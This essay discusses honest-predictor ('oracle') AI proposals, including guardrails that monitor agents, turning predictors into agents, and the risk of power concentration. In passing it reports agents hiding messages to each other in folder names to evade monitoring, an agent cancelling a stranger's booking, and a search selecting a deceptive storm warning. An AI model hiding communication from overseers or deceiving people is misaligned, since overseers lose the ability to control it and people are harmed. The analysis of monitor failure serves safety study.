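That objection is strongest where people can't check the answer. A simple program can verify each step of an oracle's mathematical proof about an AI design, even if the oracle is untrustworthy. But no such program can verify that the theorem captures what people mean by "safe", or that an enhanced person still cares about the same things as before.

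The record of forecasts about AI is also discouraging. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. Some experts regard the failures as one large correlated mistake. Others suspect that the forecasters' usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting them slightly works badly for AI. An oracle asked for advice on AI safety would be making predictions in one of the fields where forecasters have done worst.

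### Checking what other systems are about to do

Bengio first intends a more modest use for an honest predictor, which is to monitor AI agents. Companies already use other AI systems for this. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Ordinary software then compares those estimates with limits people set, and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

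A predictor is well suited to work as a guardrail because the agent comes up with the action and the predictor only has to judge it. When the agent at the gym tried to move its user up the waiting list, a guardrail would only have had to predict that the request would cancel a stranger's place.

The attack on Hugging Face would have been harder to stop. Some of the agents' earlier steps, such as creating folders whose names contained messages to other agents, looked trivial on their own. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May but didn't understand its significance. A guardrail that judged each folder separately might well have missed that too. The guardrail would need a record of all the agents' actions that the agents couldn't falsify. Lu and Bengio suggest sending copies of every action through a one-way channel to a monitor that the agents can't reach.

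False alarms are another practical difficulty. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It will stop nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. Staff who review the blocked actions will find that more than nine in ten were harmless, and may start approving them without checking.

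### Turning a predictor into an agent

The same questions can be used to choose actions as well as block them. Bengio told Wiblin that anyone with an honest predictor can ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, and get a policy by comparing the answers.

Suppose a shop wants to sell its last 500 umbrellas by Friday. A short program asks the predictor about three possible actions:

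| Action | Chance of selling out | Chance of selling out without misleading anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the price by 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Email past customers | 55% | 54% |
| Publish a false storm warning | 80% | under 1% |

For each action a, the program computes Q(G | s, a), the probability that the goal G is met given the current situation s and that action. It then carries out the action with the highest probability. If G is "the umbrellas sell out by Friday", the program publishes the false storm warning, but if G also requires that nobody is misled, it sends the email instead.

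The predictor is identical in both cases and has no preference about umbrellas. The goal comes from G, which the shop's owner wrote, and the whole system pursues it because the program is instructed to take the action with the highest probability. If the owner wanted to keep the umbrellas until winter, the same predictor would work equally well for that goal.

If the email provider blocks the message, the program adds this fact to s and queries the predictor again, and this time the price cut scores highest. The system has worked around an obstacle, like the friend who takes another road to the airport. The predictor and the program together are an agent, although neither would be one alone.

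Searching over actions also makes the predictor's errors more dangerous. Suppose the program considers 1,000 actions, each with a true 40% chance of success. The predictor is exactly right about 990 of them but gives the other ten a 90% chance. It is right 99% of the time, yet the program will always choose one of its ten mistakes. A safety condition can fail in the same way. If the predictor wrongly rates a few harmful actions as harmless, and those actions work well, a thorough search will find them.

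### Asking for a plan once

A predictor's owners could ask it for a complete plan, read it, and carry it out themselves. Some people in the online debate about oracles think this is much less dangerous than running the predictor in a loop that acts on its answers. A written plan stays the same when people start to resist it, whereas a loop produces a new plan each time. The owners can also show the plan to others before anyone acts on it.

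The opposing view is that a single plan may be safer, but nobody can be confident that it is. A good plan can include instructions for what to do if something goes wrong, and with enough of those it does much of what a loop would do. It can also include instructions to build an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI looking for the best plan has to consider all of its owner's resources, including the AI itself. For many goals, the most effective plan would be to let the AI run things.

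People who start with plans may also end up with loops for the practical reason that long plans often fail partway. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of working, and nobody can adjust it, the chance that all of them work is about 36%. The owner will want to ask the predictor again after the first failure. This still differs from an automatic loop if a person reads every new answer and sometimes rejects one, but there is little difference if the person approves everything within a few seconds.

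### Will agents outcompete predictors?

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the best-known argument that people will choose agents. The argument is partly economic. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and human approval is slow. If human checks take up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. In chess teams that paired people with computers, the people originally chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the games.

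YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said "we can really lead the users toward a different state." YouTube profited by starting to select outputs for their effects on people, which a safe predictor must not do.

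Gwern also argues that agents will be better at prediction itself, because they can choose which parts of their input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

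The proof compares the best possible systems and leaves out the resources needed to train them. Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train agents, is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Many of the advantages on the list come from choices inside the computer. The designers of a safe predictor could copy those advantages as long as they score the choices only on stored data, but they couldn't copy the ones that come from acting in the world and learning from the results.

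As of 2026, the economic part of the argument looks largely correct. Lu and Bengio describe a move from chatbots that answer questions to agents that decide how to reach a goal. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that companies are trying to make their AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. In Metaculus's first four seasons, a bot's score depended mostly on which language model it used, and some simple bots that queried a leading model just once per question finished in the top five. The software that directs research made a visible difference only after nearly everybody had switched to leading models. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Agency therefore helps with forecasting, but a good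 underlying model accounts for most of the performance. This fits a common reply to Gwern that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a huge amount of fixed data, and that making it an agent adds fairly little.

Bengio no longer asks the world to do without agents. He told Wiblin that he had put too much emphasis on the non-agentic side of his proposal, since people are demanding agents and companies are building them. After building the guardrail, he wants to build an agentic Scientist AI by asking the predictor which actions would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The last column of the umbrella table is a small example of this. He believes the mathematics behind the predictor's safety can be extended to such an agent. In April 2026 he described this extension as recent work that he had hardly discussed in public. It would have to address the problem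 that a search over actions tends to select those the predictor is wrong about.

### Advice about other people's agents

Even a perfectly safe oracle would not stop other people from building dangerous agents. Some defenders of oracles see this as a reason to build an oracle first and ask it what to do about those agents. For instance, it could estimate how much a proposed treaty or a limit on computer chips would reduce the risk.

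That is a sensible use, but it requires forecasts about AI that are both conditional and causal, and present systems have shown little skill at these. Good advice also isn't enough when several rivals have to act on it together. Each company may accept the oracle's estimate that racing is dangerous and still expect to lose if it alone slows down.

The oracle might even make matters worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models that plan well but don't act would make progress faster once agents arrive. In the umbrella example, a program of a few lines turned the predictor into an agent, so a much better predictor would immediately have made a much better agent. The post also considers whether it might be better to develop agents sooner, while planners are still weak. The best predictors could instead be kept away from people who would turn them into agents, but that would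 give a great deal of power to whoever guards them.

### Who gets to ask

Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gwern quotes, that an oracle that works exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought a lot could depend on the rules for which questions people may ask, in what order, and who hears the answers. In the bank example, whoever picks which self-fulfilling forecast to publish also decides whether the bank survives.

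A mild version of the problem already exists. Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and one start-up's co-founder expects AI systems to dominate public betting markets soon, leaving ordinary investors little chance of a profit. But forecasts have become much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If everyone can buy equally good forecasts, nobody gains much advantage from them, so the danger comes from an oracle that is far better than anything its owner's rivals can get.

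Bostrom suggested that an oracle could refuse to answer when it predicts that the answer would have catastrophic consequences. This would help against careless users and outsiders, but would do little against the owner, who decides what counts as a catastrophe and can remove the rule. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to take power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. His remedy is a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits and never use it to dominate other countries. It could be hard to detect a government breaking that last promise, because one that consulted an oracle in secret might only appear to be making unusually good decisions.
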